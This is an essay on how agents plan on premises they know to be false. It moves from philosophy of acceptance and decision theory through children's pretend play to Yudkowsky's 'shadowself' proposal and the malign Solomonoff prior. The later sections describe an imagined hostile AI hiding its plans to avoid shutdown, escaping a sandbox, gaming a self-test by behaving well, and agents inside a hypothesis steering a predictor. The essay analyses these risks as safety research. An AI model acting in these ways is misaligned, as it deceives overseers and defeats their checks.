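# How an agent can plan under a hypothesis it knows to be false

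## Believing a premise and planning on it

People often reason from premises they do not believe, and some designers of artificial agents have tried to build machines that do the same. A premise here is a hypothesis that an agent reasons from without taking it to be true. Often this reasoning does not lead to action. For example, a chess player works out what would follow if she moved her bishop, sees that she would lose it, and moves another piece. Planning is harder when the agent acts in the real world on conclusions it drew from the false premise. Nine cases of this follow, from children's pretend play to AI models that attacked real computers in 2026 while calling them simulated. Comparing them requires ideas from the philosophy of action and decision theory.

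### Belief and acceptance

In 1992 two philosophers separately argued that believing something and reasoning from it are different attitudes. One was L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*. For Cohen, belief is a disposition. Someone who believes a proposition will normally feel that it is true when the question comes up. Acceptance is a policy of using the proposition as a premise when working out, in a particular setting, how to act or what to conclude, and a person can do that whether or not it feels true. Cohen also asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept.

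William Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, adopts most of this distinction and focuses on control. Nobody can simply decide to believe something. Alston writes that if he had to make himself believe, right away, that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he would not know what button to push. Yet a defensive captain in American football can decide to line up his players on the premise that the other side will run through the middle, without being at all sure that it will.

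In *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, Michael Bratman (1992) argues that what a person reasonably accepts can vary with context, while what they believe does not. Suppose a close friend is accused of a terrible crime and the evidence against him is strong. Bratman thinks it may be reasonable to take the friend's innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, but unreasonable when sitting on the jury. Loyalty is one reason to accept what one does not believe, and the need to plan is another. A soldier who doubts that he will live through the day still plans his afternoon on the premise that he will, since he could not plan it otherwise.

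A person can also believe a premise without planning on it. In an example of Bratman's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) repeats, someone may believe that a ladder is steady but not take it for granted until she has checked. Kevin Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, collects further cases where belief and acceptance differ. One is Cohen's lawyer, who accepts for the purposes of the defence that his client is innocent while strongly suspecting that he is guilty. Lynch adds that acceptance, unlike confidence, does not come in degrees, and that it need not fit with the rest of what a person thinks. For example, a judge who acquits a man of fraud because the proof fell short may still refuse to put money into the man's next scheme.

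Philosophers disagree about what counts as acceptance. Bratman denies that it is "mere supposition or mere pretence", presumably because someone can suppose a thing and draw out its consequences without acting on it, whereas acceptance guides a decision. Alston is stricter. He holds that the football captain in his example could not accept that the quarterback will turn round and run the wrong way, and that the captain does not accept a working hypothesis if he adopts it only because he has to do something. The cases ahead need a broader sense, in which an agent accepts a premise by taking it for granted in one piece of planning without believing it, however unlikely the agent thinks it is.

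Bratman describes a man who plans a building project on a premise he does not believe, an example Fabio Paglieri quotes in full in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*. The man has to decide whether to do the whole job at once or split it into two parts, and each sub-contractor can give him only a range of possible costs. Because he is cautious, he takes it for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range, and works out on that basis whether he has enough money. He would reason differently if someone offered him a bet on the actual total, with the closer guess winning.

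Suppose the estimates for a job add up to between 80,000 and 120,000, and the builder has 110,000 in the bank. He plans for 120,000, finds that he would be 10,000 short, and splits the job. If asked to bet on the cost, he would choose 100,000. His evidence is the same in both cases, but he accepts 120,000 as a premise for planning while believing the cost will be closer to 100,000.

### Commitment

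So far the builder has only done a sum. He has to keep to his conclusion until next month if what happens on the site then is to depend on the figure he accepted. If he redid the sum every morning with the figure he believes, he would find 10,000 to spare and order everything at once.

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) explains how a conclusion lasts. He treats an intention for the future as a distinct state of mind with its own role, and he resists reducing it to a mixture of desire and belief. His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Having made the plan, he must work out how to get to the airport. Together with his other plans, it also rules out some options. He can't take the afternoon limousine, for example, because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. If he decides to take a cab at six, he will normally try to do so when the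 time comes, and in the meantime he does not keep asking himself whether to fly.

This last feature, the resistance to being reopened, is central to what Bratman calls commitment. He still has to reconsider if he comes to believe that he cannot fly on Sunday. It is less clear whether smaller surprises should prompt reconsideration. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and arrives to find the tickets more expensive than she expected, though she can afford them. She might have chosen the concert had she known the price. Bratman argues that she may still be right to go in without reconsidering, because thinking again takes time and upsets other arrangements, and the gain may not make up for that. People rarely make this calculation. They rely on habits about when to reconsider, and Bratman judges those habits by their long-run results.

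Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the same idea early. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) specified an architecture for an agent with limited computing resources, in which a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen (a different Cohen) and Levesque (1990) defined an artificial agent's commitment by the conditions under which it may drop a goal. Commitment, then, means settling on a plan so that it governs later real action, and not reopening it without new reason. This doesn't depend on where the plan came from, so an agent can commit just as firmly to a plan it worked out from a premise it rejects.

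### The zero-probability puzzle

Standard decision theory uses degrees of belief and has no separate place for acceptance. The degrees run from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are usually measured by the most that a person would, or should, pay for a bet that returns 1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as not should pay up to 0.75 for a bet that it is open, while someone whose degree of belief is 0 should pay nothing.

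Expected utility combines these degrees with values. For an action *a*, and a list of hypotheses *h* of which exactly one is true,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*h*) × U(*a*, *h*),

where P(*h*) is the probability of the hypothesis, U(*a*, *h*) is how good the outcome of the action is if that hypothesis is true, and the sum runs over the whole list. The expected utility of an action is thus the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An ordinary maximiser takes the action with the highest figure.

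The builder's choice fits the formula easily. Suppose the values are these, again invented:

| | Costs reach 80,000 or 100,000 | Costs reach 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything at once | 10 | −50 |
| Split the job | 6 | 6 |

If he gives the top figure a probability of one quarter, building at once is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−50) = −5, and splitting is worth 6. He therefore splits, without having to accept anything he disbelieves.

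This is a numerical version of Paglieri's objection to Bratman. The builder thinks the highest costs are unlikely but possible, and he badly wants to avoid running out of money. Paglieri argues that these beliefs and desires explain everything the builder does, so acceptance adds nothing to the explanation. He seems to be right about this example. But he also remarks that the builder would have no reason to act as he does if he did not believe costs could go that high, and this remark matters more here than the objection itself.

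The table bears this out. Splitting remains the better choice as long as the top figure has a probability above one in fifteen. Below that, building at once wins. At zero the two actions are worth 10 and 6, and making the disaster worse no longer helps, because −50 times zero and −50 million times zero are the same number. The point is general. Write *h*\* for the hypothesis in question and take its term out of the sum:

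EU(*a*) = P(*h*\*) × U(*a*, *h*\*) + the sum over all the other hypotheses.

When P(*h*\*) is zero and the utilities are finite, the first term is zero for every action. The ranking of the actions then depends only on the other hypotheses, so two actions that differ only in their outcomes under *h*\* rank equally. New evidence does not change this, because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the old probability by another number, and the result is still zero.

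So an ordinary maximiser that is certain a hypothesis is false cannot plan on it. A careful agent may never assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect. At one chance in a million, the builder would need to face a loss of about 4 million on the table's scale before he split the job.

### What can be changed

An agent can still act on a premise it knows to be false if someone changes one of four inputs to its calculation. These changes have quite different side effects.

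The simplest method to describe is changing the model used for planning. The agent keeps its honest probabilities for answering questions and placing bets, but works out what to do using a planning model, which has its own probabilities and may differ from the agent's best model of the real world. In the builder's planning model, the costs reach 120,000 with probability 1. Building at once is then worth −50 and splitting is worth 6, even if he is certain that the costs will be 100,000. The drawback is that the plan no longer responds to the real odds, so if he planned for costs of 500,000, he would never build anything.

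A designer can also leave the probabilities alone and change the utilities, so that every outcome in which the costs stay below 120,000 counts as 0. Only the right-hand column of the table can then separate the two actions. If the chance of costs reaching 120,000 is one in a million, the actions are worth −0.00005 and 0.000006, and a maximiser splits the job because splitting has the higher value, however small the difference. The chance must be above zero, because at exactly zero both actions are worth nothing and the agent has no preference. This method also means that the agent's bets no longer show what it believes. If money is worthless to the agent unless the costs reach 120,000, it will bet on 120,000 even though its probabilities have not changed.

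An agent can also plan on a false premise by choosing its policy while the premise is still reasonably probable and keeping to it after the premise turns out false. Suppose that, before any price is final, the carpenter offers the builder a rebate worth 16 if the costs reach 120,000, provided the builder commits to two stages whatever the price turns out to be. If the probability of the 120,000 price is one quarter, waiting and then choosing the better option is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. Committing is worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 22 = 10, so he signs. The costs then come in at 100,000. If he recalculates, he should break his word and build at once, for 10 instead of 6. His only reason to split the job is the rebate he would have received at 120,000, and he now knows the costs did not reach that figure.

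Bratman's defence of stable intentions gives only limited support to keeping the bargain, because it relies heavily on the time and effort it takes to reconsider, and here reconsidering takes a minute. But he contrasts his view with a less restricted one, which he attributes to McClennen, and conjectures that the less restricted view may suit the design of artificial planners better than it suits people.

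Finally, someone can change what the agent is told about its situation. If the builder's accountant assures him that the top figure is a real possibility, and he believes her, he will assign it a higher probability and order more cautiously using the same formula as before. But he no longer disbelieves the premise, so he will also place worse bets. If he realizes her assurance is false, it changes nothing, unless he takes it as a request to plan as though it were true.

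### Three ways for the separation to fail

Each of these methods depends on keeping the premise separate from the agent's other thoughts and actions. A label is anything that marks the premise, or the whole situation, as not real. It may be a "drill" notice on an office door or, in a computer program, a data type, a separate model, or a sentence in the instructions.

One failure is that the agent comes to believe the premise. Suppose a woman who is always late sets her kitchen clock ten minutes fast. For a few weeks she leaves the house by it, knowing it is wrong, and catches her bus. Then at eight o'clock a neighbour asks her the time. She glances at the clock and tells him it is ten past eight, and she would bet on it. She now believes the clock, which she had meant to use only for deciding when to leave.

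Conduct alone may not reveal this failure. Lynch discusses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Gordon, a CIA officer, is suspected of being a double agent. His colleagues have a lot to lose if they wrongly trust him, so they lean towards treating him as guilty. Mele reads this as a biased belief. Lynch replies that the colleagues may well think Gordon is innocent and have decided to play safe. They would take the same precautions in either case, so one would have to see what they say or bet when caution has no bearing on their answer.

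In another kind of failure, the agent's beliefs stay correct, but it carries out for real an act meant only for the simulation. Suppose a receptionist has to pretend to call the fire brigade during a fire drill. She knows there is no fire, but she dials the real number out of habit, and a fire engine arrives ten minutes later. Her case and that of the kitchen clock are both leaks, in which something that should hold only inside the hypothesis governs belief or action outside it.

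The remaining failure can happen without a leak. The alarm rings on the first Monday of the month, when the drill usually takes place, and the staff stay at their desks to finish their emails, but this time there is smoke on the stairs. They have mislabelled a real situation as a simulated one. (Mislabelling also covers the reverse, as when a new employee takes the drill for a fire and breaks a window to get out.) The staff reason sensibly from their belief that this is a drill, and staying would have done no harm if it had been one. To catch the mistake, they needed to check the stairs. Separating drills from fires more strictly in their minds would not have helped.

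## Children's pretend play

Most children start to pretend between about 18 and 24 months. A two-year-old holds a banana to her ear, says hello to her father, and later eats the banana. While she talks into it, she is acting on a premise she does not believe. Nobody has taught her to do this, and she still knows it is a banana. In *Pretense and Representation*, the psychologist Alan Leslie (1987) found this odd because young children ought to be learning what the world is like, yet when they pretend they deliberately distort it.

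### Decoupling

According to Leslie, a child who pretends adds something to a situation while seeing it correctly. She may treat one object as another (a shell is a cat), give an object a property it lacks (the doll's clean face is dirty), or make up an object that is not there. Leslie separates pretending from two kinds of behaviour that look like it. A man who jumps up because he thinks he has seen a spider on the table acts as if there were one, but he is mistaken. An infant who pushes a toy car along the floor and makes engine noises may only know that this is what people do with toy cars.

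It is hard to see how a child can pretend without damaging what she knows. Suppose her mind holds a symbol, CUP, which it links to the look of cups. To pretend that a shell is a cup, it links CUP to the look of the shell as well. If it treats the new link like the old one, CUP now covers shells, and every new game makes her symbols vaguer. She could not pretend the same thing twice, because she would now believe the shell was a cup. Leslie calls this representational abuse. Her reasoning would suffer too. Once she had stored the thought that this empty cup contains water, she could no longer infer that an empty cup has nothing in it. Other people's pretending could also mislead her. She is still learning what telephones are, partly by watching adults talk into them, so if her mother talks into a banana, she might conclude that bananas are telephones.

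Leslie's solution is modeled on quotation. Someone who reports John's remark that "the king of France is bald" has not claimed that France has a king. Leslie proposes that the child's mind similarly copies an accurate representation ("this is a banana") and puts the copy inside a mental equivalent of quotation marks. He calls this decoupling, because it stops the copy from having its normal effects on her other thoughts and her actions. Her mind can then use what she knows about telephones to rewrite the copy as "this banana is a telephone", and attach it to the banana in her hand. The original representation remains intact and in use, so she can still find the banana, grip it and eat it.

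Leslie writes the result as a three-term relation, PRETEND(*a*, "*e*₁", *e*₂), where *a* is the person pretending, "*e*₁" is the quoted premise, and *e*₂ is the accurate representation to which the child attaches it. Because *a* can be the child or someone else, she can use the same structure to record that her mother is pretending a banana is a telephone, without adding bananas to what she knows about telephones.

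A pretend premise is useful because the child can draw conclusions from it. Leslie's rule is that a conclusion keeps the quotation marks of its premise. A child knows that liquid from an overturned cup wets whatever is underneath. If a real cup of tea is turned over, she infers that the table will be wet. If she pretends that "this cup contains tea" and turns it over, she infers that "the table is wet", still in quotation marks. She therefore doesn't need a second set of physical laws for play. Leslie (1994) adds in *Pretending and believing* that she detects contradictions between two pretend claims or between two real ones, but not between a pretend claim and a real one. She can pretend that an empty cup "is full" without contradicting herself, but she does contradict herself if she pretends that it is "both empty and full".

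### The tea party

Leslie tested how ten children aged 26 to 36 months (average 32.6) reasoned during pretend play, after excluding two others who would not cooperate or pay attention. At a pretend birthday party for a toy seal, each child pretended to fill two toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back, and asked which cup was full and which was empty. Both cups had been empty all along, but all ten children said that the cup that had been turned over was empty and the other was full. If the children had been guessing, all ten would have given this answer about once in a thousand times.

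Two-year-olds could call an overturned cup "empty" just because they connect the action with the word, without imagining any tea. Other episodes in the game are harder to explain that way. The experimenter pretended to undress a toy lamb, put its invisible clothes on a bare patch of table, and bathe it in a space between four bricks. The experimenter then dipped a cup into the space and asked what was in it, and nine of the ten children gave an answer such as "water". Nine children also had the chance to dress the lamb again, and all nine reached for or pointed to the right part of the table.

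The sample of ten was small, but Leslie reports that the psychologists Paul Harris and Robert Kavanaugh replicated and extended the study, though they explained the results differently. The game shows that two-year-olds can reason from a false premise and keep track of what follows. It is weaker evidence about what they believe, since nobody asked them whether the lamb was really wet.

### Why the child does anything

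Leslie explains how the premise stays apart from belief, but he says much less about why the child acts on the premise when she could just imagine the telephone and sit still. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, the philosophers Nichols and Stich try to explain this with a model that divides the mind into "boxes", which are groups of mental states that behave alike, wherever they are in the brain. They wanted the model to fit real games, so they had ten college students act out scenes such as dining in a restaurant, being a train and being a dead cat.

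Nichols and Stich's model starts with an ordinary mind, which has beliefs, desires, and mechanisms for drawing inferences and making decisions. They add a workspace called the Possible World Box, which holds a description of how things would be under an assumption that the person may neither believe nor want to be true. A game begins when a premise such as "this is a telephone" is put in the box. Very little follows from the premise alone, so everything else the person believes goes in too.

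Some of these beliefs contradict the premise, such as the belief that the thing is a banana. Nichols and Stich reply that people resolve such conflicts all the time. For example, Stich had to change many beliefs at once when his doctor told him that President Kennedy was dead. Nichols and Stich call the mechanism that makes such changes the UpDater, and suppose that it also removes anything that conflicts with the premise from the workspace. They admit that nobody knows how it works, which is a serious gap because deciding which beliefs to remove is most of the difficulty in reasoning from a false premise.

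Once the contradictions are gone, the mechanism that draws inferences from beliefs can also draw them from what is in the workspace. For example, one student playing a cashier asked for $4.85, took a pretend twenty-dollar note and gave $15.15 in change. Players also make up events that they could not have inferred. When a diner asked for a sharper knife, the waiter brought him a Japanese sword and later pretended to behead the diner's companion with it. Nichols and Stich therefore add a component that makes up such details, the Script Elaborator.

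Nichols and Stich also asked students who were pretending that a banana was a telephone whether they were pretending that one could sometimes peel a telephone, and the students said no. Nichols and Stich take this answer to mean that the word "this" in the premise refers to the object without including its properties. Leslie's version, "this banana is a telephone", would make the peel part of the pretense.

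Leslie's theory marks the pretend premise, while Nichols and Stich's theory stores it separately. Nichols and Stich regard these as the same idea, because a mark that changes how the rest of the mind treats a thought puts that thought in a separate category. This is right as long as every process that uses the thought responds to the mark. As evidence that the separation holds, they report that none of their students had ever felt, while pretending, that they were really in a restaurant. They also cite a 1991 experiment by Gopnik and Slaughter, in which three- and four-year-olds had no trouble recalling what they had pretended, but most of the three-year-olds could not report a false belief they had held earlier. If pretending meant briefly believing, the two should have been about equally hard to recall.

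The account so far does not explain why the child acts. Nichols and Stich propose that, as the description in the workspace grows, she forms ordinary beliefs about it, such as that if this banana were a telephone, she would hold one end to her ear. She also has an ordinary desire to behave roughly as she would if the premise were true. The belief and desire then produce the action in the usual way. She believes the conditional without ever believing that the banana is a telephone.

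On this account, pretending does not raise the zero-probability puzzle. A child can be certain that the banana is not a telephone and still have a reason to talk into it, because she wants to act like someone making a phone call, and talking into the banana lets her do that.

A pretender's other desires limit how closely her actions resemble the real ones. One student, pretending that she had heard a burglar in the basement, picked up a real telephone and touched the buttons for 9-1-1 without pressing them. She wanted to act like someone calling the police, but she did not want the police to come. The receptionist who rang the fire brigade during a drill also wanted to act like someone making an emergency call without bringing anyone out, but habit overrode the second aim.

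Other philosophers think imagining moves people more directly. Robert Gordon and John Barker suggest that the child adds her pretend premise to her existing beliefs and reasons from there. Gregory Currie thinks people have imaginary desires as well as imaginary beliefs. David Velleman objects to explanations like Nichols and Stich's. He argues that a child who merely wanted to behave like an elephant would be imitating one from the outside, whereas children at play become absorbed in the part.

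Nichols and Stich test the first two of these views against difficult cases. A child may make mud pies straight after a large meal, when she does not want to eat anything. Adding "this is a pie" to her beliefs would then give her no reason to pretend to eat it. An imaginary desire for pie would give her a reason, but combined with the imaginary belief that the mud is pie, it should also lead her to actually eat the mud. Children rarely do this, and adults almost never do. Somebody pretending to be a dead cat also cannot be adopting the cat's desires, since a dead cat has none.

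The cases count most heavily against Gordon and Barker's account, on which the child would also go on believing in the pie after the game. Currie or Velleman could answer that the child doesn't eat the pie because she still knows it is mud, and that imagining a motionless body might be enough to make someone lie still. Velleman's own objection is not decisive either. People often act on a desire without thinking about it, as when they walk to work while planning dinner, so a child could want to resemble an elephant and still be absorbed in the pretense.

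Both sides can explain an ordinary game, but they differ on why the child doesn't swallow the prop. If imagining directly causes the child's actions, something has to stop her before she swallows, whereas if she only wants to look like someone eating a pie, she has no reason to swallow. Some philosophers have since proposed mixed accounts, in which imagining and accurate perception of the props guide the action together. Others argue that beliefs and desires are enough to explain pretending, which would make the separate workspace unnecessary.

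Nichols and Stich also disagree with Leslie about whether a child needs the concept of pretending to pretend. They think she doesn't, just as she can want water without having the concept of wanting. Leslie points out that children start to understand other people's pretending when they start to pretend themselves, which suggests that both depend on a single concept. Nichols and Stich answer that a child who watches her mother pretend to use a telephone may see only that her mother is behaving in a way that would suit a telephone. Leslie asks what the child then thinks is causing the behaviour, since there is no telephone. Friedman and Leslie (2007) later responded to accounts on which children see pretence as "as-if" behaviour. If Nichols and Stich are right, a label can keep a premise separate from an agent's beliefs without the agent understanding what the label means.

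### Source tags

Pretence is one case of what the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Consider the Source*, call the scope problem. People rely on a lot of information that is true only in some places or for a limited time. For example, !Kung San hunters poison their arrows with a beetle that is toxic only as a larva. A hunter who knows this can still be killed if he relies on it where it doesn't hold, so he also has to know how long the poison lasts on the arrow, whether it works on a lion as well as on a gazelle, and whether his father, who told him about it, is usually right.

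Inference makes the problem worse, because errors in premises spread to conclusions and then to further conclusions. Cosmides and Tooby compare this to a wrong entry in a running total, which makes every later total wrong, along with any decision based on one. A child who believed "this banana is a telephone" would have to correct both that belief and any false conclusions she had drawn from it.

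They suspect that the simplest minds have no defence against this and need none. Such a mind uses whatever information it contains and overwrites an entry when something better comes along. It cannot store information marked as false. Human minds, in their view, tag information with details such as its source, when and where it holds, and whether it is true. These minds can also reason from a supposition while keeping the results separate from the rest of what they know, then accept or discard the results depending on whether the supposition proves true or useful.

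Under Cosmides and Tooby's definition, a mind treats information as true when it lets that information be used anywhere and combined with anything else. This lets us define a leak without relying on what the person says she believes. If a premise can influence every decision, it is functioning as a belief, even if she would still call it make-believe.

Cosmides and Tooby are arguing about what a mind like ours would need, not reporting an experimental result. But their argument suggests where to look for failures, since a memory can outlast its tag. Children can keep the content of a memory but lose track of its source. Harris notes in *Children's Imagination* that they sometimes have trouble telling an event they saw from one they only imagined.

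### Monsters and cyanide

In 1991 Harris and several colleagues tested whether something children had just imagined would affect how they behaved outside the game. They showed young children two empty boxes and asked them to imagine a creature in one. The children generally agreed that the creature was only pretend, but when the experimenter left the room, some of them went to investigate the box they had imagined it in.

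Looking in the box does not show that the children had come to believe in the creature. Checking a box takes almost no effort, so a child who gave a monster one chance in a hundred would have good reason to look. Imagining the creature may have raised her probability by that much, and so slightly affected what she believed. It may also only have made one box more interesting than the other.

To tell these apart, an experimenter has to compare what children say with what they do. In two further experiments using the task, Tomita, Kosaka and colleagues (2003), in *Young Children's Judgments about Imaginary Objects*, asked children to show in words and in actions whether the monster was real, then watched what each child did alone with the boxes. The choice of answers also matters, because a child with a slight doubt who can only answer "real" or "pretend" has to hide the doubt or exaggerate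 it. Sharon and Woolley (2004), in *Do monsters dream?*, let preschoolers answer "not sure" when they sorted real beings from fantastical ones.

Adults provide a clearer case. In a 1986 experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, people watched sugar being poured from a shop packet into two bottles. They then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide, and put the labels on themselves. Afterwards they were less willing to drink sugar water from the bottle labelled cyanide.

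A small doubt about the contents does not explain this reluctance well. The participants had seen the sugar go in and had chosen where to put the labels themselves, so the cyanide label gave them no information about what was in the bottle. They would presumably have bet that both bottles held sugar. The label seems to have affected their actions without changing their beliefs. In a 1990 follow-up, Rozin and colleagues used a label that read "not sodium cyanide", and people were reluctant again. This label was true and should have reassured them, but it still contained the word "cyanide". Marking something as unreal or absent evidently does not cancel every effect of mentioning it.

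The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls such effects imaginative contagion. She means cases in which imagining or pretending something has an effect that one would expect only from believing or perceiving it. Fear is a familiar example. In a recorded conversation that Nichols and Stich reproduce, a four-year-old girl suggests to a boy her age that they pretend a monster is coming, and he refuses because it is "too scary". Nichols and Stich also cite an experiment by David Buss in which men's hearts beat markedly faster when they imagined their partners having sex with someone else.

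Nichols and Stich offer a tentative explanation of the boy's fear. If the workspace and the store of beliefs hold thoughts in the same format, any mechanism that can read one can read the other. This allows a child to use her everyday knowledge of spilled liquids at a pretend tea party. They suspect that the mechanisms that produce emotions can also read both. In that case, the shared format that makes pretending possible would also explain the boy's fear, and he could be afraid while knowing that there was no monster.

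Currie thinks the fear is useful. In his view, imagination evolved for trying out plans, and during a trial run thoughts still produce their usual feelings but don't lead to action. Someone who imagines walking up to a tiger feels some of the fear in advance and can drop the plan. Nichols and Stich find this too narrow, since people also imagine things they have no plans about, such as what heavy rain would do to the house. But if Currie is even partly right, cutting the emotions off from imagination would remove one of the warnings people can get from imagining a bad plan, though it might also make the sugar water easier to drink.

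## A simulated hostile self: Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal

The false premise in pretend play is often about an object, but an agent can also reason from a false premise about itself and ask what it would do if it were ignorant, muddled or cruel. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should do this as part of its development. He was then at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The near-book-length work sets out a design for a "Friendly AI", his term for a hypothetical machine that makes real plans and benefits people. A few pages describe these exercises, which he called "wisdom tournaments".

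### What the exercise is for

Yudkowsky thinks people owe much of their wisdom to their faults. He suggests that people might never have needed science if they did not defer to authority or defend positions they had already taken, and that much of moral philosophy began as a way to correct for selfishness. An AI built without these faults would have had no practice in correcting them, so its designers could not tell how it would cope with a fault they had not foreseen.

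When designers expect a problem, they build in an answer to it, so ordinary testing shows only that their answer works. Yudkowsky wants the AI to simulate what would have happened if the problem had come as a surprise. If it would have failed, it changes itself so that it would have succeeded. The change must not give it more advance knowledge of the right answer than the human programmer had when she solved the problem.

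Suppose the programmers have told the AI that a certain clever argument for deceiving them is unsound. The AI sets that knowledge aside, considers the argument as if for the first time, and is persuaded by it. To correct this fault, it needs something more general than the fact that this argument is unsound, and something it could have had beforehand, such as a distrust of any argument that recommends deception. An AI has an advantage over people here because it can suppress a memory and solve the same problem repeatedly.

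The harder tournaments change more than the AI's knowledge. Yudkowsky's list includes unreliable simulated hardware, random changes to the software, false information about facts and ethics, and an instinct to kill and destroy. He expected the most powerful lessons to come from cases where the imagined AI was close to turning against people or had already done so.

The premise affects the AI's real actions because the AI rewrites part of itself based on the result. The AI must still know that the premise is false. Early in the book, Yudkowsky rules out any safety method that relies on the AI believing false information, because he thinks such methods will fail in the long term.

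### Why not run a copy

In Yudkowsky's proposal, a tournament must give the AI accurate, useful information about how it would behave with different knowledge or ways of thinking. The tournament must not put real errors into the AI or make it possible for the imagined self to take hostile action.

The obvious way to simulate a hostile version of an AI is to copy the AI, alter the copy, and run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment for code that programmers do not trust. This would give accurate information and leave the original's mind intact, but the copy would really have hostile goals and make plans. Yudkowsky writes that a sandbox only means that "one small barrier has been posed to the hostile AI's escape". He sees the same threat in any simulation where the imagined AI runs more or less on its own.

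### The shadowself

Yudkowsky says he is not sure how to get around this problem. His best idea is a "shadowself", which the AI imagines inside its own mind instead of running as a separate program. The imagined concepts and images exist alongside the real ones but have different programmatic types.

In programming, a type records what kind of data something is, and so which operations can use it. In a language that checks types, multiplying a surname by a price is an error. Yudkowsky gives no code, but presumably the part of the AI that carries out goals would act on a "goal" and not on an "imagined goal", even if both had the same content. The type serves the same purpose as the quotation marks in Leslie's account of pretence.

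Suppose the AI wants to know how it would react to being switched off if it valued its own survival above human lives. It imagines having the goal of surviving by any means and the belief that the programmers will switch it off tonight, then works out what this imagined self, the shadowself, would think next. The shadowself decides to hide its plans from the programmers. The AI sees this thought and, with its own judgement unaltered, recognises that hiding the plans would be wrong. The shadowself cannot see the AI's thoughts. The AI has now learned where those premises lead, and can stop the exercise or correct the shadowself. It watches above all for the shadowself forming goals such as "breaking out", "becoming real" or "influencing the true AI".

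Yudkowsky adds that it would be safer to imagine only part of the altered personality, and that the AI can remove all of the shadowself's knowledge of shadowing. He would limit a young AI to "cognition tournaments", which alter its reasoning but not its goals. It would hold tournaments that alter its friendliness only once it knows itself well enough to imagine exactly what it would do.

The AI then estimates how bad the situation could get and builds two layers of safeguards, one able to handle problems twice as bad as the estimate and the other ten times as bad. It should treat the weaker layer as if it were the only one, which is itself a case of planning on a premise known to be false. If that layer ever fails, the stronger one takes over and the AI gives up wisdom tournaments, perhaps permanently. The rule is strict because a failure of the weaker layer would suggest that the estimate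 was badly wrong, and the AI used the same estimate to set the stronger layer's capacity.

### The lesson as a channel

If the types work, the AI will not mistake "kill" in its memory for one of its own goals. But the tournament is useless unless the real AI learns something from the imagined thoughts. It has to conclude that it would deceive its programmers if it had those goals. This is an ordinary belief about a hypothetical case, like the one Nichols and Stich attribute to a child with a banana, and it may well be true. The AI then changes itself because of that belief, so the shadowself's behaviour affects what the real AI becomes, through the output that the designers wanted.

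A shadowself that guessed its situation could exploit this by behaving well wherever a lapse would lead the AI to repair a weakness. The AI would then conclude that it had no such weakness. The types would not catch the trick, because no imagined goal would have been treated as a real one. The AI would have to find the intention among the shadowself's thoughts. It can see them all, but it also has to understand them, including plans that the shadowself never states as plainly as "influencing the true AI".

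Removing the shadowself's knowledge of shadowing may not prevent this either. A few pages earlier, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that understood a safeguard's purpose deeply enough would reinvent the safeguard if someone deleted it and all the ideas behind it. A shadowself of similar intelligence might likewise work out that it was in a tournament.

The AI could make the shadowself less capable or stop it sooner, but it would then learn less. If the AI halts the exercise as soon as the shadowself tries to affect the real world, it learns that a hostile version of itself would try to escape, but not what methods that version would use or whether they would work.

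### Reasoners inside a hypothesis

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a predictor that could face a similar problem even if nobody asks it to imagine a hostile mind. His post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, concerns an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument in more detail, using "malign" to mean that agents inside the predictor's hypotheses can steer its predictions towards their own ends.

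The Solomonoff prior gives each string of symbols *x* a probability in proportion to

Σ 2^(−*L*(*T*)),

where the sum runs over all programs *T* that print *x*, and *L*(*T*) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict what follows 0101, the predictor compares the probabilities of 01010 and 01011.

Some short programs compute whole universes from simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. The inhabitants could work out that their universe is simple and is therefore a hypothesis for anyone using this prior. If they wanted to influence that person, they could make their universe's output match the person's data for a long time, then differ when an important decision depended on the next prediction.

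Suppose only two programs fit everything a camera has recorded so far. One describes our universe and the camera in 1,000 bits. The other takes 990 bits and describes a universe whose inhabitants are imitating the camera's data. The shorter program gets 1,024 (2^10) times the weight of the longer one, so the inhabitants almost entirely determine the next prediction.

The roundabout explanation could be shorter than the direct one. Xu compares this to a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type nearly every character ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is to type one command in this laborious style and use it to run the rest in ordinary Python. Similarly, a program that predicts the camera directly has to single it out from everything else in our universe, which may take a great many bits. A program that contains the inhabitants of another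 universe doesn't need to specify which cameras matter, because they can work that out for themselves.

Xu guesses that a universe with such inhabitants might take 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify, while the circumstances of an important decision would take at least a million. The inhabitants can also concentrate on predictors whose version of the prior favours them. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion would qualify, which would give them an advantage of about 20 to 30 bits. These figures show how the argument could work, but nobody has measured them.

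The argument does not apply directly to the shadowself. When an AI predicts the world, it gives no weight to a hypothesis it knows is false. But in a tournament the AI is working out how it would behave if it were hostile, and the shadowself alone determines the answer.

### Replies and premises

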